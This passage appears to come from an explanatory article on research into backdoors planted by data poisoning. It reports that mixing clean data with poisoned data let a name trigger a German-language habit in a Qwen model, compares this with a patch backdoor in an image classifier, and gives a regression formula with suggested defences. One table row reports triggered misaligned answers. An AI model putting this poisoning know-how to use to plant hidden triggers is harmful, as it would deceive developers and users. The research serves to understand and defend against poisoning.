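| Writing like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
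| Reading a digit from an untampered class as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The first three rows are for a Qwen model with 8 billion weights, and the last is for a small image classifier. The classifier's training data included digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch and the label 7, and the test was whether the patch also made it label 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. The patch almost always worked on the digits from 0 to 4, with or without clean data. So clean data spread an existing backdoor to new digits in the classifier, whereas in the German experiment no backdoor was visible until clean data was added.

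Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of telling two causes apart. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the task of writing numbers always occur together, so either could account for the German habit. Training tends to link the habit to the task, the more prominent feature, so it doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. Clean lists show the same task without the habit, which leaves the name as the explanation. A few levels with the coin elsewhere had helped the CoinRun agent in the same way, but here the model learns the attacker's rule from the contrast.

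They put this into a simple regression model, in which the fraction of the habit that the trigger brings out is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how hard it is to train the model to link the habit to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% when 100,000 closely matched clean examples are added. This resembles the German result, but the researchers chose these constants for illustration, so the resemblance doesn't test the theory. The formula also doesn't explain why a Gemma model learned the habit from 50,000 or more poisoned examples without any clean data.

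The formula suggests how these results fit with the earlier ones. When matching clean data is plentiful, the last term almost vanishes and L depends only on the number of poisoned examples, as Souly and colleagues found. Their further-training experiments always included an equal number of harmful requests that lacked the trigger and were answered with refusals, so they could not have seen what happens without this clean data.

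A suspicious batch of data may look harmless when a developer trains a test model on it alone, but cause a backdoor when mixed with the other training data. The evidence comes from small models that were given further training on data the researchers constructed, not from pretraining, so nobody knows how often this happens by accident. Removing the names from all the examples eliminated the German answers in all nine settings tested. Clarke and colleagues therefore suggest removing features that identify where each batch came from, such as templates or tags, before mixing data, though they have not tested this as a defence.
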